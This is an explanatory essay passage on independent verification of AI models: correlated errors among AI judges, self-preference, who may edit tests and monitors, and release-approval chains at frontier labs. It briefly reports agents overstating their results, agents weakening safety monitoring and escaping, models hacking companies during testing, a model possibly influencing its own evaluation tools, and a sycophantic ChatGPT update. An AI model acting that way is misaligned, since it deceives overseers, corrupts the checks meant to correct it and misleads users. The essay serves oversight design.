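Test data also becomes outdated as the world changes, even if nobody misuses it. In one of McGregor and Hostetler's invented cases, G-Corp and N-Corp each sell an app that identifies objects in photographs. Whenever a major manufacturer releases a new phone, G-Corp's data team photographs a standard set of objects with it and adds the pictures to both the engineering and the evaluation data. N-Corp's data team moves on to other projects after the launch. Its app does badly on pictures from newer phones, and gets even worse on them when the engineers try to improve it using the old pictures.

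To notice such changes, the verification team needs the solution team to build monitoring into the product, such as an alert when the inputs no longer resemble the test data. For the cancer model, the alert might go off when a hospital installs a new scanner or starts screening younger patients. Monitoring won't reveal a gap that was in the test data from the start, though. McGregor and Hostetler note that most speakers in Amazon's standard test for devices that listen for the word "Alexa" have a Nebraska accent, so a device can pass without anyone knowing how well it understands people with other accents.

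New test data is expensive, since even a basic test of the cancer model can take about 12,000 scans. A company that plans to replace the evaluation data after every three attempts has to budget for this at the start, or it will be tempted to allow a fourth attempt on the old scans. It can recover some of the cost by giving the old scans to the solution team as engineering data once the verifiers have finished with them.

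Before switching to new test data, the verifiers should run the version already in use on both the old and the new data. If it scores 84% on the old scans and 80% on the new ones, the new test may be harder, the patients may have changed, or the engineers may have tuned the model to the old test. The verifiers need to find out which before anyone adjusts the pass mark or scores the next candidate. Harder scans might justify a lower pass mark, but tuning to the old test would mean that the old score had overstated the product's performance.

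## Keeping checks independent when AI systems build and test the model

Separate teams and hidden test data protect the verifiers' verdict from people who want to release the model. They offer less protection if both groups delegate their work to the same AI system.

Suppose the teams working on the cancer model share a coding assistant. Radiologists view a chest scan as if they were facing the patient, so the left lung appears on the right of the image. The solution team asks the assistant for code that converts a position on the image to the name of a lung. The assistant gets the sides backwards, and the product reports every tumor in the wrong lung. The verifiers then ask the same assistant for a scoring script. It makes the same mistake when converting the radiologists' marks to lung names, so the product's wrong answers match the script's and the product passes.

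AI agents can already do much of the solution team's work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 that searched the literature, devised training methods and used them to reduce ten failings, such as deception, in a target model. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues consider this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. That argument is weaker if an AI model also wrote the benchmark or grades the answers.

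### Separately written programs that failed together

In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, several programmers write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started trying many versions of a program now that language models have made them cheap to produce. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

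Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a simple program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been only about 126 such tests, given how often each program failed.

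About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, more than one student checking whether three points lay on a straight line considered only one of the two ways this can happen. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so recruiting from a second university hadn't prevented them.

Advocates of the method suggested that testers can assume an answer is right when two versions agree on it. A company makes the same assumption when it accepts an answer because two AI models agree on it.

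The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. They also thought extra versions could still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicted. Some advocates of using multiple versions criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

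A company also can't establish independence by testing. If two programs each independently fail once in a million runs, they will fail together once in a trillion runs, and nobody can run enough tests to confirm that. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence for software that has to be extremely reliable.

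### Shared errors between language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was 60% on a leaderboard of 71 models, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

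Models from the same developer were more likely to agree, but only by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. If a leading developer picks the best rival model as its judge, the judge's errors may therefore overlap heavily with those of the developer's own model.

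A judge model that shares errors with the model it grades can pass a model that should fail. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, and the pass mark is 82%. A stronger model grades the answers without an answer key. This judge gets 100 questions wrong, including 80 that the first model also got wrong. If the two choose the same wrong option on 60% of those 80, the judge accepts 48 wrong answers. It also rejects the first model's right answers to the other 20 questions. The score is then 82.8%, which is a pass. If the two had chosen their wrong options at random, the score would have been about 80.7%.

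Kim and colleagues found that AI judges inflated the scores of weaker models, in some cases significantly for models from their own developer. The judges scored stronger models too low, because a judge can't credit a right answer to a question it got wrong. Scores that are too low are the more worrying error in a test for dangerous abilities, since an older judge could understate what a new model can do.

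Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that removes the agreement two models would reach by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on about 81% of four-option questions if they were independent. If they agree on 95%, their similarity score is about 0.73, where zero means they agree no more than independent models would.

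Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge tended to score it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a link remained for all nine judges after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the Qwen model).

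Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they found only correlations. Both studies used models from before mid-2025 and questions with definite answers, so their exact figures may not apply to current models or to open-ended safety judgments.

The data team has its own reason to label the scans with a different model from the one that helps design the cancer model. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. If the company uses one model for both jobs, it loses some of that benefit as well as some independence.

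### When a model judges its own work

A model can also favor its own work over work from other sources. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this bias in language models used to judge outputs.

More capable models may still favor their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability didn't reduce this self-preference and could make it worse.

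A model that runs a test can mistake the effects of its own errors for findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment at Epoch AI, the group behind FrontierMath, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and Astra treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a test of cyberattack skills, the same mistake could make a dangerous model look harmless.

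Agents may also exaggerate what they have achieved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results. Verifiers should therefore start from the raw outputs and use an agent's summary only to decide where to look.

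### Ranking AI auditors

A company that uses AI to check AI can still choose how independent the checker is. *Verify and Protect Before You Trust* (Tam, 2026) describes a process for national statistical offices, where AI assistants can now write programs for new survey methods. A statistician sets the targets, the assistant writes the code, and an auditor checks the result against something the assistant didn't produce. Tam ranks auditors by three levels of independence.

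| Auditor | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh session of the same model | Slips that the first session didn't recheck | Errors that the model tends to repeat |
| A model from another provider | Errors peculiar to the first model or its family | Errors that AI models have in common |
| A check outside AI, such as a human reviewer, a separately built benchmark or real data with known answers | Errors that AI models have in common | Mistakes by the reviewer or in the benchmark |

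Tam requires at least the second level. He argues for the ranking from principle and does not measure how many errors each level catches. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the second level improves on the first less than it appears to, because much of the overlap remains when the provider changes. For a system that could kill someone, the third level seems a more sensible minimum.

Tam's own project shows why a fresh check matters. He used an AI assistant to program a new way of choosing survey samples. The method produces ranges that should contain the true figure 95% of the time, but for employment in New South Wales they did so in only 70% of 50 trial samples. Tam found a likely cause and changed the method, and the rate rose to 98% on the same samples. He then tried 50 fresh samples, using a second program in another language, and the rate was 86%.

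The margin of error Tam gives for the 86% figure runs from 73% to 94%. This narrowly excludes the 95% target, although he says the margin includes it and so considers the result consistent with the target. The change may therefore not have fixed the problem completely. He changed the samples and the program together, so it is unclear which of them lowered the figure, but the original 98% was too high either way.

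An early version of one checking script contained a made-up figure and treated partly artificial data as real. Tam removed both errors before drawing any conclusions. He also discloses that his AI code review used a second session of the same kind of assistant, which falls short of his own minimum standard.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its published report on the model, describes a fairly careful separation between the people involved. Three teams tested the model for dangerous capabilities and summarized the results, a fourth reviewed and criticized their report, and the chief executive and another senior official made the decision.

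Anthropic also disclosed in the card that its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation tools, analyze results and fix problems under time pressure. It warned that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the tools that measure it. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6 because it thought its standard training was unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals of that kind, and it had found no evidence of them.

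The second reason is partly circular, since Opus 4.6 had worked on the evaluation tools. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic acknowledged this problem without resolving it. Both reasons also concern only a model with bad goals. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made their mistakes innocently, and a model could likewise repeat an innocent mistake in its test code. Anthropic did warn that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, which could let such a mistake through.

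In his review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that most of the card was Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. He also quoted the commentator Peter Wildeford, who credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail but called for independent evaluators "with real authority".

Anthropic got an outside review of a related report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It found several of the supporting claims weak and suspected that other similar behaviors might have gone undetected. Such a review can expose a poor argument, but reviewers may need to rerun the tests to find a bug that changed a score.

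An older model can do some of the grading. According to unofficial notes, also titled *Claude Opus 4.6*, Opus 4.6 graded and reviewed transcripts when Anthropic assessed the model's successor, Claude Mythos Preview. This keeps a model from grading itself, but the judge still comes from the same family. This arrangement falls short of Tam's second level, and a weaker judge may understate its successor's abilities.

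### Who may edit tests, graders and monitors

*Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs*, from the SE-ML catalogue of engineering practices, requires that software checking a deployed model's outputs share no code, weights or runtime dependencies with the model. The checker should test outputs against explicit criteria and record every result, pass or fail, in a log that nobody can secretly alter.

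A company can extend this rule to testing before release. The candidate model should not help build or grade its own formal test, but other AI models can, within limits.

| Item | What other AI models may do | Who approves changes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and pass marks | Comment on drafts | Product and verification teams |
| Evaluation data and answers | Draft items and look for errors | Data team and verifiers, after people check a sample |
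| Test code | Propose changes | A verifier who can explain what each change does |
| Graders | Grade answers, once verifiers have compared them with human graders | Verification team |
| Monitors | Sort alerts and suggest improvements | Two people, at least one from outside research |
| Logs | Add entries | Nobody may edit or delete them |

The company should enforce these limits through account permissions, because an instruction in a prompt doesn't prevent an agent from editing a file. OpenAI's agents have already weakened some of its safety monitoring.

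Teams will be tempted to break the rules when a deadline is close. If the test software breaks the night before a launch, the candidate model may be the fastest debugger available. The verifiers could give it a copy of the faulty code, without any evaluation data, and ask for a diagnosis. A verifier would then write the fix and run the repaired test on an older model with a known score. If that score changes, the team has to find out why before it tests the candidate.

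Using another provider's model as a judge exposes the evaluation questions to that company. Verifiers can avoid this by running a downloadable model on their own machines. That model may be less accurate than the best commercial model, so they have to measure how often it is wrong.

Suppose the judge approves 84% of the cancer model's written explanations, and the pass mark is 82%. Radiologists regrade 300 random approvals and 100 random rejections without seeing the judge's grades. They find that 5% of the approvals were wrong and 10% of the rejections should have been approvals. The corrected score is

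0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.10 ≈ 0.814

or about 81.4%, with a margin of error of roughly two points either way. The uncorrected score looked like a pass, but the corrected one is too close to call. The radiologists should regrade more answers, and until they settle the matter the model hasn't passed.

Verifiers can test their AI reviewers in a similar way, by planting faults in a copy of the test code. Suppose they plant 20, and one model misses four while another misses five. If the misses were independent, the models would miss about one fault in common. If both miss the same four, the second model has caught nothing that the first missed. Twenty faults are too few for a precise estimate, but they can show whether the second reviewer is worth paying for. Some of the planted faults should depend on knowledge of the subject, such as which side of a scan shows the left lung. A radiologist should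 choose those without asking an AI model for ideas.

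## Deciding who signs off and who can overrule them

A company with independent tests and testers still has to decide what happens when the testers reject a product. N-Corp's verifiers could in practice only give advice, and the company overruled them in the story of the 30 countries. The rule is easier to agree on before there is a product to argue about, because by launch week everyone knows whose project a stronger rule would stop.

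### Four powers a verification team can hold

Suppose that four days before a launch, the verifiers find that the cancer model misses too many tumors in patients over 80, but the head of product still wants to launch.

If the verifiers can only advise, the chief executive can read their report and still launch on schedule. The executive answers for harm to patients if the model is bad and for the lost time if a good model is delayed. An advisory role requires few resources and lets the executive consider facts that the verifiers don't have. But the executive can ignore the advice by doing nothing, because the model launches on Monday even if nobody has read the report.

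A team with the power to delay can hold the launch for a fixed period, say 14 days. If the verifiers are wrong, the company loses two weeks of sales and hospitals get the product two weeks late. That is a small loss when more testing could answer the question, for instance by showing whether the missed tumors all came from one hospital. If the team can renew the delay whenever it likes, it can block the launch indefinitely. If the launch goes ahead automatically on day 15, the product team only has to wait, so it is safer to require someone to sign off on the launch.

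Giving verifiers the power to block a release, subject to appeal, reverses the default, so the model stays unreleased until a named person or body lifts the block. The verifiers are responsible for a mistaken block until someone appeals, and whoever lifts the block is responsible for what follows. This lets the company correct the verifiers' mistakes without allowing the product team to ignore the verifiers. It works badly if the appeal goes to someone whose bonus depends on the launch, or if appealing is so easy that the product team appeals every block.

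With a final block, nobody can release the model until the verifiers change their verdict. The verifiers are then responsible for the harm from blocking a sound model as well as from approving a faulty one. While they hold back a sound model, it can't find patients' tumors, and this harm is easy to overlook because nobody can name those patients. A final block makes most sense when the harm from release can't be undone and falls on people outside the company. It also means the verifiers don't have to bargain. A board that can replace the head of verification or rewrite the rules can still get around a final block, though this takes longer and more people will notice.

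### The case for letting an executive accept a risk

Giving verifiers the last word can block useful releases. If they are blamed for every harmful release and get no credit for a useful one, they have a reason to flag too much. They may also know little about a release's benefits. A hospital with no radiologist on the night shift might be better off with a model that misses 7% of tumors than with no model at all, and the chief executive is more likely than the verifiers to have heard from that hospital.

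Naming one accountable person also makes it harder for everyone to assume that a colleague has dealt with the problem. If the chief executive has to sign a statement accepting the risk, nobody can later claim that a committee made the decision.

This argument is weaker when someone else bears the harm. Executives are expected to risk the company's money on products that may be late or unpopular. But an executive who accepts a higher rate of missed tumors is risking patients' lives, and may receive a bonus for the launch before anyone has counted the missed tumors. A company could therefore let its chief executive accept commercial risks without further approval, require the board to decide on risks to patients, and name a few dangers that no one may accept.

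### What overruling does to the error rate

Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate systems are unsafe. If the verifiers flag 90% of the unsafe systems and 10% of the safe ones, they flag 90 of each, so half of their flags are right.

If an executive overrules half the flags in that record to correct for the verifiers' excessive caution, but can't tell which flags are wrong, half of the overruled systems will be unsafe. The company will then release 45 unsafe systems that the verifiers caught, as well as the 10 they missed.

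| What happens to the flags | Unsafe systems released | Safe systems released |
|---|---|---|
| Every flag stands | 10 | 810 |
| A second review overrules half, mostly the mistaken ones | 28 | 882 |
| An executive overrules half at random | 55 | 855 |
| An executive overrules half at random, and discouraged verifiers flag only 60% of unsafe systems | 70 | 855 |
| Nobody checks | 100 | 900 |

Random overruling raises unsafe releases from 1% of candidates to 5.5%. If the verifiers then become discouraged and flag only 60 of the 100 unsafe systems, they miss 40, and the executive releases 30 of those they flagged. Unsafe releases rise to 7% of candidates, compared with 10% with no checking. The company still pays for a verification team, but the team prevents only a third as many unsafe releases as it did without overruling.

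Discouragement also makes the remaining flags look worse. The verifiers now flag 60 unsafe systems and 90 safe ones, so only 40% of their flags are right. An executive who notices this decline may start to overrule more flags. Overruling three quarters of them would bring unsafe releases to 8.5%, and each step would seem to confirm that the verifiers are unreliable.

The second row assumes that an appeal panel looks at new evidence and lifts 80% of the mistaken blocks, but also 20% of the correct ones. The panel lifts as many blocks as the executive who chose at random, but it releases 27 more safe systems and 27 fewer unsafe ones because it can partly tell them apart. How often a company overrules its verifiers is therefore a poor measure of the damage unless the company also finds out how many of the systems released this way were unsafe.

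Even a good panel has to weigh the two kinds of error. If *q* is the chance that a flagged system is unsafe, releasing it does more good than harm on average only if

*q* × harm of an unsafe release < (1 − *q*) × benefit of a safe release

If the verifiers are wrong half the time, *q* is one half, and release is justified only if the benefit of a safe release is larger than the harm of an unsafe one. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the panel needs enough new evidence to bring *q* below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

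All these percentages are invented. A company could estimate its own by giving its verifiers a mix of sound systems and systems with known faults, but few companies have enough releases to measure the rates precisely.

### Formal and real authority

The drop from 90% to 60% is an assumption, but economists have a theory of why people investigate less when a superior is likely to overrule them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and comes largely from knowing more.

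In their model, a boss and a subordinate have several possible projects, some of them terrible, so neither wants to choose blindly. Each can work to find out which projects are good. If the boss learns enough, she picks her own favorite. If she learns nothing and the subordinate does, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough that she expects it to be better than doing nothing. The boss has formal authority in both cases, but in the second the subordinate has made the decision.

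The subordinate's effort therefore matters only when the boss hasn't informed herself. If she does so with probability *E*, and getting his own way is worth *b* to him, a small increase in his chance of finding the answer is worth

(1 − *E*) × *b*

for each unit of increase. Suppose she used to form her own view of 20% of proposals and now does so for 50%. The reward for his effort falls from 0.8*b* to 0.5*b*. If each extra bit of investigation costs him steadily more, with a cost that grows as the square of his effort, he will investigate three eighths less. Handing him formal authority would restore his effort, but the boss would then have to live with his choice when their interests differ.

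A verification team fits this pattern fairly well. A chief executive with 30 products can't study every test report, so a team that can only advise may in practice decide most releases. But it loses that influence on the launch the chief executive cares about most. Extra scrutiny from the chief executive can also backfire if it leads the verifiers to check less themselves.

A formal veto can also be useless. In the story about the system that discriminated by location, a veto would not have helped N-Corp's verifiers, because they had no data that gave them a reason to use it. If a busy chief executive gets all her information from the product team, that team has the real authority, whatever the organization chart shows.

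The model leaves out some things that matter in verification. Its subordinate wants to get his way, but many verifiers would keep looking for faults out of professional pride or fear for the patients. The model also has no third party who gets hurt, so the boss has every reason to listen, as a bank does when its own money is at stake.

A company can reduce the discouragement without giving up the right to overrule. It can require whoever overrules a verdict to answer the verifiers' findings one by one, so that their work has an effect even when they are overruled. It can also tell the verifiers afterwards how the system performed.

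### OpenAI's chain for releases

OpenAI set out its approval chain in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reads the test results and the plans for safeguards. It can recommend a release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. The group tries to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

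OpenAI Leadership, the framework's term for the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI added that its leadership can decide without the advisory group taking part, so the group can't "filibuster".

The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Regular turnover brings in fresh views, as OpenAI intends, but a member who has objected to several launches might reasonably wonder whether they will be reappointed. The group has firmer authority over some earlier steps. It approves the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, and it decides whether a model falls under the framework when that is unclear.

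Only the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the framework doesn't require the committee to approve a release beforehand. If the board reverses a release a week after launch, OpenAI can take the model off its servers but can't undo what people did with the model that week.

This chain may no longer apply. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wrote Version 2 when it had no model at the "Critical" level, its highest danger rating, and expected to update the framework before it had one. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave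 its Astra model that rating for cybersecurity.

### A veto over training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that a developer should be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI presented the guidelines as early ones that would change.

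*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how a training run would get approved. The team responsible for the run writes a case for its safety. A colleague then looks for weaknesses in the case, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The case goes to a group of senior leaders that includes a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

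Under the guidelines, a run also pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert within a set time. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in performance reviews.

According to Bu, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the company had paused training in late September, for the second time in three months, after another escape by its agents.

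The three vetoes are weaker protection than they look, because two of the people who hold them are there to represent research. They may well be cautious, and a chief scientist can spot dangers that others miss, but they also want the run to produce a better model. Only the head of safety's veto adds independence, and after the July reorganization the head of safety worked under the research side of the company. Using that veto could mean stopping a project their own boss wants to finish. All three also read the same safety case, so a mistake in it could mislead them all unless the dissent report catches it.

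A company that copies this arrangement should state whether the chief executive can overrule a veto. If so, the veto can be appealed, and the company should name who hears the appeal. If not, three people have the final power to block the company's most expensive work, and the company should expect pressure on whoever uses that power first.

### Anthropic's two signatures and its trust

At Anthropic, approval centers on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Under the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, the company's own experts write the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

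If both must agree, the officer has something close to a veto. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them, and the two are not equals in most companies. The officer also has several jobs that can conflict, such as approving deployments, interpreting the policy and proposing changes to it.

Normally, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, receive the report and the decision after the two executives have approved them. They can object, but the executives don't need their consent first. But if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

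Executives under competitive pressure have a reason to find that argument convincing, as they do with OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals, so it is sensible to send it to people further from the competition. However, somebody first has to decide that the argument played a "major role", and the executives who approve the report seem best placed to decide that it didn't.

In April 2026, Anthropic also authorized the trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop a release. They get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their findings may arrive when the model is already in use. Anthropic wants to move toward having the outside review finished before the board and the trust do theirs.

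The companies also differ in who can change the rules, which matters because an executive who can rewrite the approval process can bypass anyone in it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the leadership decides, as it does for a release.

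Board approval doesn't make a rule permanent, though. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's original promise to pause if its protections fell short. That promise was something like a final block, but it lasted only until Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

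### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind gives the decision to a corporate governance body instead of a named executive. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of several "critical capability levels" can be released publicly only after that body finds its safety case adequate. Formally, the body can therefore block a release, but its independence depends on who sits on it and whether the people sponsoring the launch have a vote.

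Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, the executives responsible for its AI governance program, or their delegates, make the final decision on deploying a model. They first receive an assessment of the model and a recommendation. Microsoft also committed to pausing development and deployment if it identified a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce. Delegation is practical in a company with so many products, but it can leave a hard decision to someone with less standing to refuse.

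None of the four companies gives its testers the final power to block a public release. The testers supply evidence, and senior staff weigh it against the benefits. Under Aghion and Tirole's theory, the testers may still have considerable real authority over routine releases. The formal rules matter most when a release is contested.

### Approval for use inside the company

A sign-off required only before public release comes too late to prevent some dangers. Suppose the data team uses an unreleased cancer model to label scans for training the next model. The unreleased model hasn't been used on patients yet, but every tumor it misses is labeled as healthy tissue in the new dataset. If it also labels the evaluation data, the verifiers may never find the errors.

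More capable models can pose a more direct danger because they write code and run experiments on the company's own computers. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought missing safeguards were potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents but didn't say which. Gioino notes that OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were also running without their usual monitoring when they hacked three companies during testing.

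OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers part of this. It applies to significant agents that only OpenAI staff use, if they are substantially more capable than what came before. A model rated "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical", needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before large-scale internal use. OpenAI attached no such explicit condition to a High rating for biology or self-improvement. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

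*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, welcomed the new version's attention to internal use as a large improvement. It objected that the sections on safeguards didn't set a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Approvers who must decide whether safeguards are sufficient, without knowing how sure they need to be, have a lot of latitude to approve them.

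OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, covers models in internal use only "in some cases", for risks that come from a model getting around human oversight. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for continued development and internal use. The company refers readers to the decision chain in the Preparedness Framework for details. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

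Anthropic relies more on explaining its decisions afterwards. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, which leaves open how many internal uses need approval. The company can begin using a model internally between Risk Reports, but the next report must discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. Staff could already have been using the model for weeks when the 30 days begin.

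Google DeepMind's 2025 framework extends the safety-case review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Microsoft's rule covers deployment in general, and a company that adopts it should specify whether use by its own staff counts as deployment.

Verifiers have to run a model to test it, so a company can't require full approval before anyone runs it. It can instead approve access in stages. The first approval depends on containment, since there are no test results yet. The model runs on isolated, monitored machines with no internet access. After the first tests, a second approval might let a few dozen engineers use it on copies of the company's code. A third, based on the full results, would let it change real code or help train other models. Each wider permission requires a signed approval, which the verifiers can withdraw.

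"Large-scale" also needs a numerical limit. The limit should depend on what the model can access as well as how many people use it, because ten agents with permission to change the training code may be more dangerous than a thousand employees using the same model to summarize meetings.

### Matching the power to the decision

A company doesn't have to give its verifiers the same power over everything. For the cancer model, the rules might look like this:

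| Decision | Verifiers' power | Who can go ahead over their objection |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the layout of the report that doctors see | Advise | Head of product |
| Launching with a disputed or unexplained test result | Delay for 14 days | Chief executive, by signature after the delay |
| Using an unreleased model to label training scans | Block subject to appeal | Chief executive, after hearing the data team |
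| Launching after the model missed an agreed pass mark | Block subject to appeal | A board committee with no stake in the launch date |
| Letting the model clear scans that no doctor will read, without a completed safety test | Final block | Nobody |

The block in the last row is final, but it applies only when a test is missing, so the verifiers can't use it to impose their own standard of safety. Once they have run the test, a bad result falls under the pass-mark rule and the company can appeal. Another company might also rule out appeals for some bad results, especially if a single failure could kill many people.

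Even a sensible table needs rules for absences, delays and unclear cases. If the head of verification is ill, a named deputy should hold the same powers. If the board committee can't meet before the launch date, the block should stand. If two rows could apply, the verifiers should choose between them, because a product team with that choice would soon start labelling unreleased models as layout changes.

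## When a negative verdict is set aside

Companies seldom announce that they have overruled their own reviewers. Three decisions that became public are OpenAI's 2025 update of ChatGPT, Google's 2023 launch of its chatbot Bard, and the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. In each case, people who had examined the system had doubts, and the organization went ahead anyway. Those doubts ranged from vague unease to a written recommendation not to launch.

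### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Before launch, the company ran automated tests, had experienced staff chat with the new version, and tried it on a small number of users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the staff who tested it felt its behavior was "slightly off".

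The testers didn't identify the fault, which was sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but OpenAI hadn't explicitly included it in the hands-on testing, and no launch test measured it. Some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI doesn't name the person or group that made the decision. It says the choice was between launching an update that had good results and holding it back because of "subjective flags". It launched the update because the trial users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

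The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed, because OpenAI was judging the model partly by a measure it had just trained the model to raise. This is the situation Goodhart's law describes. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial counted ratings of the same kind, along with other measures of what users preferred. OpenAI's early assessment was that the added signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. More trial users would only have given a more precise estimate of how much people enjoy flattery. The expert testers used a different standard, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

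In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's own, Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated tests and user trials. That seems right, but the testers hadn't delivered a formal verdict. By OpenAI's account, they only expressed unease, and the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. A company that logs only formal objections would have recorded no override here.

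OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgment. It also promised sycophancy tests, fuller release notes and, in some cases, an early trial for volunteers. The new tests should catch sycophancy next time. Acting on testers' judgment could catch a fault that nobody has a test for yet, but OpenAI didn't explain how many testers must object or who weighs their objections against good scores.

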